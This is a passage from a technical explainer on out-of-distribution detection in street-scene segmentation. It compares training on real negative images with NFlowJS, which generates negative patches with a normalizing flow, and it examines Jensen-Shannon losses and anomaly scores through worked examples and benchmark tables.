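The DINOv2 model's mIoU on Cityscapes fell by about 2 points from 83%. In another experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA lost 2.5 points. They consider this a poor trade-off for many applications, because known objects fill nearly every frame and unknown ones are rare. One remedy is to leave the segmentation network unchanged and train an external module to detect anomalies. UEM, which does this, reached an AP of 94.4% on ObstacleTrack, close to the best result.

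Some of the designs that Bevandić and colleagues tested lost more segmentation accuracy. Replacing softmax with K yes/no classifiers gave the highest AP in their comparison but lowered mIoU by 7 points, because the classes no longer compete for each pixel.

Training on real negative images can also increase false alarms, and the increase may not show up in AP. On the simulated StreetHazards scenes, an OOD head raised AP from 7.3% to 19.7% compared with maximum softmax, but it also raised FPR95 from 38.1% to 56.2%. The detector's most confident alarms became more accurate, while it did worse on the anomalies that are hardest to find. Multiplying the head's output by the softmax score lowered FPR95 to 30.9%, with AP at 18.8%.

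How well negatives work also depends on the street images used alongside them in training. In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues trained the same OOD head with two different inlier datasets. AP on WD-Pascal was 13.9% with Cityscapes alone and 46.8% with the more varied Vistas. A network trained only on clean images of cities in and near Germany treats much of WildDash, with its snow, fog and foreign roads, as an anomaly, and adding more negatives does not fix this.

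### The coverage objection

In the preprint abstract of the NFlowJS paper, Grcić and colleagues give one reason for replacing real negative images, which is that such images "are unlikely to cover all modes of the entire visual world". A car's camera may record objects that are missing from any finite training collection. If the network has learned to assign low confidence only to the kinds of objects in that collection, it may still assign high confidence to its predictions on other unknown objects.

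Grcić and Šegvić illustrate the problem with points in a plane instead of images. The known data form two overlapping clouds centred on the origin. Most of the training negatives lie to the right of the vertical axis, while the test anomalies surround the known data on every side. A small neural network trained to separate known points from negatives finds an accurate boundary on the right. On the left, where there are few training negatives, it classifies many anomalies as known points. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of all anomalies also flags 26.5% of the known points. Adding an estimate of how dense the known data are at each point reduces this to 14.5%.

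The example shows how such a failure can happen, but Grcić and Šegvić put the gap there deliberately. The gap's position causes the failure more than the limited number of negatives does. A million more points on the right would leave the left side open, whereas a few hundred spread evenly around the clouds might be enough. A broad collection of photographs could also leave whole directions empty, and we can't tell whether it does from its size alone.

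Some results suggest that networks generalise well beyond the categories in the collection. The two 2019 detectors of Bevandić and colleagues, trained on ImageNet, also flagged toy-brick constructions, digital noise, text and the bonnet of the camera car, none of which is nominally an ImageNet category. Both failed to outline birds on a road accurately, although ImageNet-1k has dozens of bird categories. In these cases, having a category in the collection was neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate detection, and the birds' small size may have mattered more. A small sample of COCO photographs was enough for Chan and colleagues, which also suggests that networks generalise beyond the categories in the collection.

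Narrow collections of negatives do fail, however. The most readily available negatives are the parts of Cityscapes images that annotators left without a class, and Blum and colleagues trained a network to have high entropy there. Bevandić and colleagues list its AP on Fishyscapes Static as 27.5%, compared with 15.4% for the entropy of an ordinary network. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, its AP was 1.7%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary network. Chan and colleagues also found that training on these unlabeled parts did not carry over to other test sets, which they attribute to a lack of variety.

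A broad collection can be unsuitable too. Grcić and Šegvić ran two tests in which the 20 classes of Pascal VOC were known and other everyday objects were unknown, with ADE20k as the source of negatives. When the training images came from Pascal, uniform-target training reached an open-mIoU of 34.1%, compared with 13.2% for the maximum logit without negatives. When they came from COCO, it reached 7.7%, compared with 9.8% for the maximum logit. Grcić and Šegvić suggest that ADE20k may not be an adequate source of negatives for the second test. The two methods also use different scores, so the negatives may not account for the whole difference. Still, a collection that helps in one setting can fail to help in another, and the mismatch between negatives and known images is easier to see when the known images are aerial photographs.

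### The overlap objection

In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Grcić and colleagues raise a different objection, that real negatives may overlap with the test anomalies and make the evaluation too optimistic. This can happen alongside the coverage problem, in which a detector fails on the road because the collection lacks the objects it meets there. A benchmark full of objects seen in training would then hide the gaps in coverage.

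Researchers already try to prevent another kind of overlap, between negatives and known classes, by cutting out ImageNet boxes or discarding COCO photographs with cars or people. Neither step removes the categories that appear as anomalies in the test. Chan and colleagues stress that their training and test data come from separate datasets, so the network never saw the test objects themselves. But they acknowledge that the test contains dogs and their negatives contain cats, which look partly alike. COCO also has a dog category, which a filter for Cityscapes classes does not remove.

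For WD-Pascal the overlap is almost complete, since its anomalies are all animals and ImageNet-1k includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Sets of real obstacles also have some overlap. ObstacleTrack contains stuffed toys and LostAndFound contains a football, while COCO has categories for teddy bears and sports balls. The large gains in the DINOv2 comparison could therefore also be partly due to overlap, even though the test objects were not pasted into the images. We cannot tell how much from the scores alone, and Blum and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with their changing test set.

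Grcić and colleagues list the early OOD head's AP as 96.8% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static and 31.3% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Methods that use no negatives also do much better on Static, so this gap alone doesn't show that training on negatives caused it.

| Method | Negatives | AP, Static (%) | AP, LostAndFound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 12.9 | 1.8 |
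| Feature density | None | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| Standardized maximum logit | None | 52.1 | 31.7 |
| Void classifier | Unlabelled Cityscapes content | 45.0 | 10.3 |
| OOD head | ImageNet boxes | 96.8 | 31.3 |

Such a gap therefore doesn't prove overlap. Anomalous pixels are about eight times as common in Static, which raises AP for any detector, and its objects are larger. Comparing the detectors with each other is more informative. The OOD head is level with the standardized maximum logit, which uses no negatives, on real obstacles, but is 45 points ahead of it on Static. Something about Static therefore suits the OOD head in particular. It could be the shared categories, the use of pasted objects in both training and Static, or the larger objects, on which OOD heads do better anyway.

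An experiment by Grcić and Šegvić helps to separate these. They trained DenseHybrid with negatives from ADE20k, using either objects cut out along their outlines or plain crops of the photographs. Cut-out objects gave an AP of 68.4% on the validation images of Static, and crops gave 47.7%. The figures were 63.7% and 62.1% on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, and 76.2% and 76.6% on those of AnomalyTrack. Cut-outs thus helped most on Static, where the test anomalies are also cut-outs. This fits the suspicion that detectors learn to recognise signs of pasting. It isn't conclusive, because the validation part of Static has only 30 images and cut-outs also did better on the real obstacles of ObstacleTrack, by 86.0% to 74.2%. Complete objects may simply be better examples of what can lie on a road than pieces of wall and floor.

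None of this directly measures the effect of shared categories. To measure it, researchers would have to train the same network twice, once with all the negatives and once without the categories that appear in the test, and compare AP for those categories. They would also need a control run that removes equally many unrelated categories, since any removal makes the collection less varied. They would have to decide how much to remove, too, because training on cats partly prepares a network for dogs. Grcić and colleagues raise the overlap objection but don't report such a test, and neither do Bevandić and colleagues or Chan and colleagues. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research examines how the choice of outliers affects detection. The objection is therefore plausible, and a good reason to distrust a score of 96.8% on pasted objects, but the size of the effect is unknown.

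## Generating negative patches with a normalizing flow

A generator trained only on street images can supply negatives without outside photographs, so the negatives don't depend on the categories of a collection such as COCO, which may reappear among the test anomalies. But a good generator of street images produces more street images, which are useless as negatives. NFlowJS therefore trains the generator together with the segmentation network, so that the patches stay close to street content but the network's class predictions for them are uncertain.

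### An invertible map with an exact density

The generator is a normalizing flow, an invertible function $f$ that turns an image patch $x$ into an array of numbers $z$ of the same size. Training adjusts $f$ until the entries of $z$ for real patches resemble independent draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The flow then generates a new patch by drawing each entry of $z$ from this Gaussian and computing $x = f^{-1}(z)$.

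Invertibility also gives the exact density of any patch. Take a single number and let $f$ halve it. An interval of length 2 becomes an interval of length 1 with the same total probability, so the density at $x$ is half the density at $z$. With many numbers, the correction comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. This gives the change-of-variables formula:

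$$p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|, \qquad \ln p(x) = \ln p_Z(f(x)) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

A colour patch of 64×64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so its Jacobian has about 151 million entries. Computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix of that size at every training step would be far too slow. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solved the problem by building $f$ from affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, keeps the first, and scales and shifts the second by amounts computed from the first:

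$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2\, e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. Suppose the input is (1, 3) and the networks output $s(1) = -0.693$ and $t(1) = -1$. Since $e^{-0.693} = 0.5$, the layer returns $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 3 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Its Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ * & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry marked $*$ depends on the derivatives of $s$ and $t$, but it does not affect the determinant, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Here the determinant is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693, which equals $s(1)$.

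We can run the layer backwards from (1, 0.5). The first number is still 1, so the networks give the same $s$ and $t$ as before, and $x_2 = (0.5 + 1) \times e^{0.693} = 3$. The calculation never inverts $s$ or $t$, so both can be as complicated as the designer likes.

If this layer were the whole flow, the log-density of (1, 3) would be

$$-\ln 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 0.5^2) - 0.693 = -3.16,$$

which is a density of 0.043. A standard Gaussian without the layer has a density of about 0.001 at that point, so the layer makes it some 40 times as probable.

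Each layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and alternates which part stays fixed. The layers' log-determinants add up, and the flow is inverted by inverting each layer in reverse order. For images, Dinh and colleagues split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern in some layers and split the channels into halves in others. Between these two kinds of layers, a squeezing step turns each 2×2 block of pixels into one location with four times as many channels.

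*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that coupling layers are fast in both directions but less expressive than more general flows. Stacking them makes up for much of the difference. Real NVP needed 3.49 bits per colour value to describe the small photographs of CIFAR-10, while PixelRNN, which generates an image one value at a time, needed 3.00 (fewer bits mean a better fit).

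Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over real patches. The Gaussian term alone would reward shrinking every patch towards zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. The log-determinant counteracts this because it falls as patches shrink. Halving all 12,288 values of a 64×64 patch lowers the log-determinant by 12,288 × 0.693, or about 8,500. *The Coupling Within* (2026) describes the same training recipe and notes that flows regained attention with TarFlow, a transformer-based flow from 2025.

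Because $s$ and $t$ are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position, the same flow works on grids of different sizes. It takes $3hw$ random numbers as input to generate a patch of height $h$ and width $w$, so one trained flow can produce patches that imitate both a small box and a large animal.

### From a GAN to a flow

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a generator and a classifier together for whole images. They wanted the classifier to give uniform predictions on unfamiliar images, and argued that negatives close to the training data would be the most useful. In a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, they first scattered 100 negatives over a 100-by-100 square, and the trained network was still overconfident in areas near the known points. When they drew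 the 100 negatives from a central 40-by-40 square instead, the network was confident only around the known points, even when tested across the larger square.

In one of their image experiments, the negatives clearly failed to cover the test anomalies. The known images came from CIFAR-10 and the negatives were photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the classifier detected 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of scenes from another collection, LSUN. A classifier trained without negatives detected 14.0% of the LSUN scenes.

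Lee and colleagues then replaced the house numbers with the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. They added a term to the usual loss of the generator:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ln(1 - D(G(z))) + \beta\, \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p(y \mid G(z)))\big].$$

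The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the generated image as real. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the classifier's prediction to the uniform distribution $U$. It equals the uniform-prediction loss $L_{\text{out}}$ used with real negatives, minus the constant $\ln K$. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss on real images and the KL term on generated ones.

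The share of LSUN scenes detected rose to 39.1%, although the classifier had trained on no outside images. The team did, however, use 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose $\beta$ and other settings.

*Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2020) replaced the GAN with a Real NVP flow and adapted the method to segmentation. The generated patches were pasted at random positions in 512×512 crops of street images. Each patch had sides of 64 to 144 pixels and covered between 1.5% and 8% of the crop. The KL loss inside the patch had a weight of 0.001.

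Grcić and colleagues also tested whether a learned generator is needed, by pasting in patches of Gaussian noise instead. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, AP was 3.9% without negatives, 4.9% with noise and 6.8% with flow patches scored by maximum softmax. FPR95 was 30.8%, 27.0% and 26.8%, respectively. Flow patches were only slightly better than noise on this comparison. Most of the improvement came from dividing the logits of the flow-trained network by 10 before the softmax, which raised AP to 16.5%. They do not report this figure for the noise-trained network, so it is unclear how much of that result depends on the flow.

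NFlowJS keeps the overall design but uses DenseFlow, a stronger flow with skip connections, and trains both networks separately before joining them. An early version of its paper, *Dense anomaly detection by robust learning on synthetic negative data* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2021), gives two reasons for staying with flows. Models that generate one pixel at a time are too slow to supply patches during training. Variational autoencoders, another common type of generator, need both an encoder and a decoder in GPU memory, and large street crops already take up much of that memory.

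### One training step of NFlowJS

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the segmentation network and $\gamma$ those of the flow. A training step on one street image $x^+$ goes as follows.

1. Draw a height and a width between 16 and 216 pixels, fill an array $z$ of that size with Gaussian numbers, and run the flow backwards to get a patch $x^- = f_\gamma^{-1}(z)$.
2. Pick a random position in the street image. Save the crop $x^c$ that lies there, and paste the patch over it to make the mixed-content image $x'$.
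3. Run the segmentation network on $x'$. Outside the patch, compute the ordinary class loss. Inside, compute a uniformity loss $L_{\text{neg}}$, which is zero when all K classes have the same probability and grows as the prediction becomes more confident.
4. Run the flow forwards on the saved crop $x^c$ to get its log-density.
5. Compute the gradients and update both networks.

With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the two networks minimise

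$$L_{\text{seg}} = -\sum_{i,j} (1-m_{ij}) \ln p_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x') + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, L_{\text{neg}}^{ij},$$

$$L_{\text{flow}} = -\ln p_\gamma(x^c) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, L_{\text{neg}}^{ij},$$

with $\lambda = 0.03$. NFlowJS uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for $L_{\text{neg}}$, where the 2020 method used KL.

The uniformity loss appears in both formulas because its gradient reaches both networks. It passes back through the segmentation network to the pixels of the patch, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each pixel. From there the chain rule carries it through the inverse flow to the weights $\gamma$:

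$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{neg}}}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{neg}}}{\partial x^-} \cdot \frac{\partial f_\gamma^{-1}(z)}{\partial \gamma}.$$

For example, the coupling layer with two numbers generates $x_2 = (0.5 - t) \times 2$, which is 3 for $t = -1$. Suppose the uniformity loss falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in $x_2$. Since $x_2$ falls by 2 for each unit increase in $t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $t$ is (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. The training step therefore lowers $t$. At $t = -1.1$, the same random numbers give $x_2 = 3.2$ and reduce the loss by 0.1. The likelihood of the saved crop also contributes a gradient for $t$ in the same step, possibly in the opposite direction.

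Sending gradients through two networks takes a lot of memory. In the 2020 experiments, a batch of four images with the largest patches needed 9.6 GB. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduced this to 5.6 GB but took more computing time. NFlowJS uses the flow only in training, so a vehicle running the trained model doesn't need this extra memory or time.

For AnomalyTrack, ObstacleTrack and LostAndFound-noKnown, Grcić and colleagues trained on 25,231 images from Cityscapes, Vistas and WildDash 2. In the first stage, the segmentation network trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data) on ordinary street images, while the flow learned the distribution of 64×64 crops from Vistas. In the second stage, both networks trained together for 15 epochs on mixed-content images. The learning rates were much lower than at the start of the first stage, so the second stage adjusted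 the existing segmentation network. Street crops measured 768×768 pixels, so a patch covered between 0.04% and 7.9% of the crop. An experiment took about 38 hours on one GPU. For the other road tests, Grcić and colleagues trained on a single source: Vistas for WD-Pascal, Cityscapes for Fishyscapes, and the simulated training scenes of StreetHazards for its own test.

The team tested the value of separate pre-training on the validation images of two road sets.

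| Pre-trained before joint training | AP, AnomalyTrack (%) | FPR95, AnomalyTrack (%) | AP, ObstacleTrack (%) | FPR95, ObstacleTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 56.9 | 27.8 | 90.5 | 1.0 |
| Segmentation network | 61.4 | 21.7 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| Both networks | 63.3 | 19.8 | 95.8 | 0.1 |

Pre-training the segmentation network accounts for most of the gain. Grcić and colleagues explain that it makes the network less likely to overfit to the synthetic patches. It probably also helps the flow, since an untrained segmentation network's predictions are uncertain for every input and its gradient contains no useful information about what is familiar.

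Pre-training the flow adds only about two points of AP on AnomalyTrack and one on ObstacleTrack, even though a flow that starts from random weights imitates street images poorly, at least early on. This suggests that the patches do not have to follow the distribution of street images very accurately, although the flow without pre-training does improve during the second stage.

### Why the patches should end up at the edge

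The likelihood and uniformity terms have opposing effects on the flow. Raising the likelihood of real crops makes the samples look more like streets, which the segmentation network classifies with high confidence. This increases the uniformity loss, whose gradient then alters the patches until the network's confidence falls. The samples should settle where the two gradients cancel, similar enough to real crops to be fairly probable but different enough to fit no class. In a two-dimensional toy example, Grcić and colleagues show generated points surrounding the known classes. The classifier trained with these points has low confidence everywhere outside the data, while an ordinary classifier has low confidence only between the classes.

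However, the flow and the segmentation network both minimise the uniformity loss, so the segmentation network can also reduce it by learning to recognise generated patches, from their rectangular outline or some peculiarity of texture, and giving uniform predictions there. The loss and its influence on the flow then drop to nearly zero. The likelihood term draws the samples back towards ordinary street content, until they are so realistic that the segmentation network can no longer tell them from real content. The outcome depends on how quickly each network learns and on the weight $\lambda$.

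Grcić and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.03 because this value did not reduce segmentation accuracy on the known classes. They chose 0.001 for the 2020 method in a similar way, using a single held-out image. The weight also determines how strongly the uniformity loss pushes samples away from the data, so the samples' distance from the edge of the data is a side effect of choosing a weight to preserve segmentation accuracy.

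A patch can also produce a nearly uniform prediction while staying within the distribution of street images. One example might be a blurred mixture of wall, pavement and vegetation, which also occurs in real crops. Training the network to give uncertain predictions on such mixtures would increase false alarms on ordinary scenes without doing much to improve its detection of unknown objects.

### Covering every kind of street content

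Grcić and colleagues also argue that a flow covers more of the training data than a GAN does. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the data's modes, which are clusters of similar content such as asphalt, foliage or sky. Negatives from such a generator might lie around asphalt but not foliage, so the segmentation model would have no negatives to learn from at the edge of the distribution near foliage.

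Their argument compares the terms that affect each generator. Writing $p^*$ for the distribution of real crops, the GAN generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\ln(1 - D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[L_{\text{neg}}(x)],$$

while the flow minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\ln p_\gamma(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\gamma}[L_{\text{neg}}(x)].$$

Both terms of the GAN's loss are averages over images that the generator produces. If it never produces foliage, neither average includes any, and convincing pictures of asphalt can keep the loss low. The flow's first term is an average over real crops, including those of foliage, so assigning them low probability directly raises the loss.

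Suppose half of all crops show asphalt and half show foliage. If a flow divides its probability equally between the two, this division contributes $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ to its average loss. If it gives foliage only 1%, the contribution is $-0.5 \ln 0.99 - 0.5 \ln 0.01 = 2.31$, which grows without limit as foliage's share approaches zero.

The argument is sound, but it describes only a tendency in training. With a perfect discriminator and unlimited capacity, the ordinary GAN objective also reaches its optimum when the generator reproduces the whole data distribution. In practice, the generator receives gradients only at the images it currently produces, and these may not move it from producing asphalt to producing foliage. As Grcić and colleagues point out, the argument applies to any generative model trained to maximise the density of the data, not just to flows.

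The second term, the uniformity loss, leaves a larger gap because it is averaged over generated samples, for the flow as well as for the GAN. The likelihood term makes the flow produce both asphalt and foliage, but no term requires it to move samples of both towards the edge of the distribution. The flow could lower the loss by distorting foliage, where predictions may already be uncertain, and leave its asphalt samples inside the distribution. It can therefore cover street content well without covering the edge well.

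### Covering the data is not surrounding it

A few dozen points can enclose a cluster of data in a plane, but the patches have between 768 and about 140,000 dimensions. In the 12,288 dimensions of a 64×64 patch, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular. Joint training produces about 378,000 patches over 15 epochs, with one patch per image. If each lay in a random direction from the centre of the data, the patch closest in direction to a new random anomaly would still be about 87 degrees away from it. Grcić and colleagues expect the negatives to "encompass the inlier manifold", given enough data and capacity, but their two-dimensional illustration cannot show whether this happens with images.

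Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, examined the same difficulty for small greyscale images. They assumed that real images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An outlier can then be off the surface, or on it but outside the region where the data lie. If 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits lie near an 8-dimensional surface, 776 independent directions lead off that surface at every point. Covering all combinations of these directions around each training image would take an enormous number of samples.

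Yet a few samples were enough when Vernekar and colleagues generated outliers of both kinds with a variational autoencoder and trained a classifier with an extra class for them. With digits as the known data and a threshold that accepted 95% of them, the classifier wrongly accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the GAN method of Lee and colleagues. With pictures of clothing as the known data, the classifier wrongly accepted 4.1% of digits and the GAN method 87.4%.

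Networks evidently generalize from a few negatives to many directions absent from training, so the geometric argument alone does not rule out success on street scenes. But these images have plain backgrounds and only 784 pixels, and the team left colour images for future work.

Flows may have an advantage in generating negative patches. A typical GAN or variational autoencoder turns a short list of random numbers into a whole image, so its samples lie on a surface of few dimensions. A flow uses as many random numbers as the patch has values, so its samples can leave such a surface in any direction, though they may not resemble unknown objects.

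Even a complete ring of negatives may not be enough if the network becomes confident again farther out. Lee and colleagues offered only an intuition that the effect of training at the edge "might propagate" to the rest of the space. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two clusters of points in a plane and negatives placed close around them. A network trained to give uniform predictions on the negatives was highly confident at many points farther away. The problem disappeared when the negatives filled the whole test area.

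Their explanation builds on Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the training data, except in directions where the two fastest-rising logits rise at exactly the same rate. Training at the edge does not make these rates equal. Lee and colleagues' toy result may have looked better because their nearby negatives filled a square instead of forming a thin ring.

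Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not carry over directly to images, but the problem appeared at moderate distances in their two-dimensional example. NFlowJS also uses negatives near the edge of the training data and a uniform target, so an unknown object that looks nothing like a street could in principle receive a more confident label than one that resembles a street.

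Vernekar and colleagues recommend an explicit reject class for the negatives. This worked in their experiment because the reject class took over the outer regions, but they cannot guarantee that it will do so in general. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class with their GAN images and found it worse than the uniform target. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the images caused this result, because in their own two-dimensional test the GAN produced points near the data but left much of the edge uncovered. Lee and colleagues had avoided this problem in their toy demonstration by using a classifier already trained on outliers from the surrounding area, but the generator is supposed to provide those outliers.

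### What the generated patches look like

After joint training on street images, the flow produces patches that resemble road, sky, cars and buildings; after training on aerial images, it produces patches that resemble lakes and forests. The flow has clearly adapted to its data, but the patches do not look like unknown objects. Grcić and colleagues describe the patches' variety as limited compared with ImageNet or COCO. They also report that some patches contain parts very similar to real street scenes, which the segmentation network labels confidently. Because these parts lie inside the distribution rather than at its edge, they chose a loss that penalises confident predictions only mildly.

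Grcić and colleagues do not measure how far the patches lie from the edge. The flow's own density would be a poor measure, because typical samples from any generative model have typical densities under that model. A second flow, trained only on real crops and then frozen, could provide a more independent measure. If the patches are at the edge, most of them should have lower densities under this second flow than held-out real crops, but higher densities than photographs of unrelated objects. The result would still need careful interpretation, since flows sometimes assign high densities to simple images that look nothing like their training data.

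A simpler test would be to cut the gradient between the two networks. The flow would then learn only to imitate street scenes, and any drop in detection accuracy would show how much it helps to push the generated patches towards the edge of the training distribution. The ablations of NFlowJS vary the loss, the type of generator, the pre-training and the scaling of the logits, but they don't remove this gradient.

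*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) comes closest to such a test. The experiments use StreetHazards and a small, fast segmentation network with an added OOD head. In three versions, the network is also trained to estimate density, as in DenseHybrid, and these versions differ in the gradient that reaches the flow. All the versions below use the DenseHybrid score, which combines the outlier probability with the density.

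| Gradient sent to the flow, besides likelihood | Density loss in segmentation training | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon uniformity loss | Yes | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| OOD head and density losses | Yes | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| OOD head loss only | Yes | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| None | No | 12.1 | 21.7 |

The kind of push made little difference to AP. Without any push, AP was 3.5 to 4.6 points lower, although FPR95 stayed within the range of the other versions. The version without a push also lacked the density loss, so either change could explain the lower AP. But with real negatives from ADE20k, removing the density loss slightly raised AP, from 23.8% to 24.6%, so the missing push is the more likely cause.

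Training on imitation street patches can produce a poor OOD head. In the last version, the head had an AP of 3.8% and an FPR95 of 69.1% when used alone as the anomaly score, compared with 22.5% and 31.3% for an OOD head trained on ADE20k objects. Delić and colleagues note the large gap between scoring rules but do not explain the failure. Most plausibly, the head learned to tell the flow's patches from real streets using features that unknown objects do not share.

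## The training loss on generated pixels and the score at test time

Some of the flow's patches contain a convincing stretch of road or sky, which the segmentation network rightly labels with high confidence. The training target for those pixels is still the uniform distribution, so a loss that rises too steeply with confidence also lowers the network's confidence on real road and sky, which produces false alarms in ordinary scenes. NFlowJS therefore uses a loss that levels off at high confidence. At test time, it uses the negative of this loss as the anomaly score.

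### Three distances from the uniform distribution

Let $U$ be the uniform distribution over $K$ classes and $p$ the network's prediction at a pixel. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so there are two versions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\ln K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \ln K + \sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

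Forward KL is unbounded, because $-\ln p_k$ grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Reverse KL is $\ln K$ minus the entropy, so it never exceeds $\ln K$, and minimising it maximises entropy.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(U,p) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m), \qquad m_k = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac1K + p_k\right).$$

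Each $m_k$ is at least half of $1/K$ and at least half of $p_k$, so the ratios inside the logarithms never exceed 2. The divergence therefore stays below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for any number of classes. The largest possible divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.22 for two classes and 0.59 for 19.

The table works through the two-class case. The "push" is the derivative of the loss with respect to the leading class's logit, so it measures how strongly a training step lowers that logit.

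| Probability of leading class | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL | Push, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.045 | 0.017 |
| 0.9999 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

As confidence goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, forward KL more than doubles, while JS rises only slightly and reaches its ceiling. The gradient with respect to the logit settles at 0.5 under forward KL but almost disappears under JS, so training with JS hardly changes a very confident prediction.

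This can affect ordinary content such as road. Suppose the network labels a real road pixel correctly with probability 0.99. The ordinary class loss then pushes the road logit up with a strength of 0.01. If a patch contains an equally convincing road pixel, and the loss inside patches has a weight of 0.03, as in NFlowJS, forward KL pushes the road logit down with a strength of 0.015, which outweighs the push from the real pixel. JS pushes it down with a strength of 0.0005, a twentieth of the real pixel's. Real road pixels are far more numerous, but each convincing patch pixel cancels part of what the network learns from them.

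Forward KL with a much smaller weight would also protect real road. The 2020 method of Grcić and colleagues used forward KL with a weight of 0.001. At a confidence of 0.99, this gives a push of 0.0005, about the same as JS with a weight of 0.03. At a confidence of 0.9, its push is only 0.0004, compared with 0.0018 for JS. JS therefore corrects the network more strongly where it is moderately confident, and about equally where it is nearly certain.

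Grcić and colleagues chose JS from the f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. They plotted the loss at every generated pixel at the start of joint training on street images. The losses had a long tail of very high values with both versions of KL, but not with JS. They attribute the tail to generated pixels that look like real street content. In the first version of the paper, they describe the Pearson divergence, another f-divergence, as even stricter than KL.

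### A convincing patch as a wrong label

A generated pixel that looks like ordinary road but has "uniform" as its target resembles a training example with a wrong label. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied JS as a loss for wrongly labelled images. They use adjustable weights for the target and the prediction instead of one half each. The rescaled loss behaves like cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, when nearly all the weight is on the prediction. When nearly all of it is on the target, the loss behaves like the mean absolute error, which is provably robust to randomly wrong labels.

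The choice of loss can greatly affect accuracy when labels are wrong. When Englesson and Azizpour replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the accuracy of classifiers trained with cross-entropy fell from 95.8% to 87.7%. With generalised cross-entropy, an earlier robust loss, accuracy was 92.8%. The result does not carry over exactly to NFlowJS, because each CIFAR-10 label is a single class, while the target in a generated patch is uniform over the classes.

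Robust losses also tend to slow learning and may cause the network to underfit the data. NFlowJS risks leaving the network very confident about a patch that looks nothing like a street. Training should correct this mistake, but the JS loss depends only on the prediction, so its gradient is as small as it would be for an equally confident prediction on a convincing piece of road.

This also affects the flow, because its gradient passes through the same logits. The more realistic a patch is, the less the uniformity loss moves it away from real street content. Less realistic parts of the same patch can still change the flow, but the loss may leave the flow's most realistic samples almost unchanged.

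### From divergence to anomaly score

At test time, the network computes its logits $\mathbf{s}$ as usual. The largest logit gives the known class, and the JS divergence gives the anomaly score:

$$s_{\text{JS}} = -\,\mathrm{JS}\big(U,\ \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{s}/T)\big),$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. The minus sign is necessary because the divergence is zero for a uniform prediction and largest for a certain one, so a low divergence marks an anomaly. With 19 classes, the score runs from −0.59 for a certain prediction to 0 for a uniform one.

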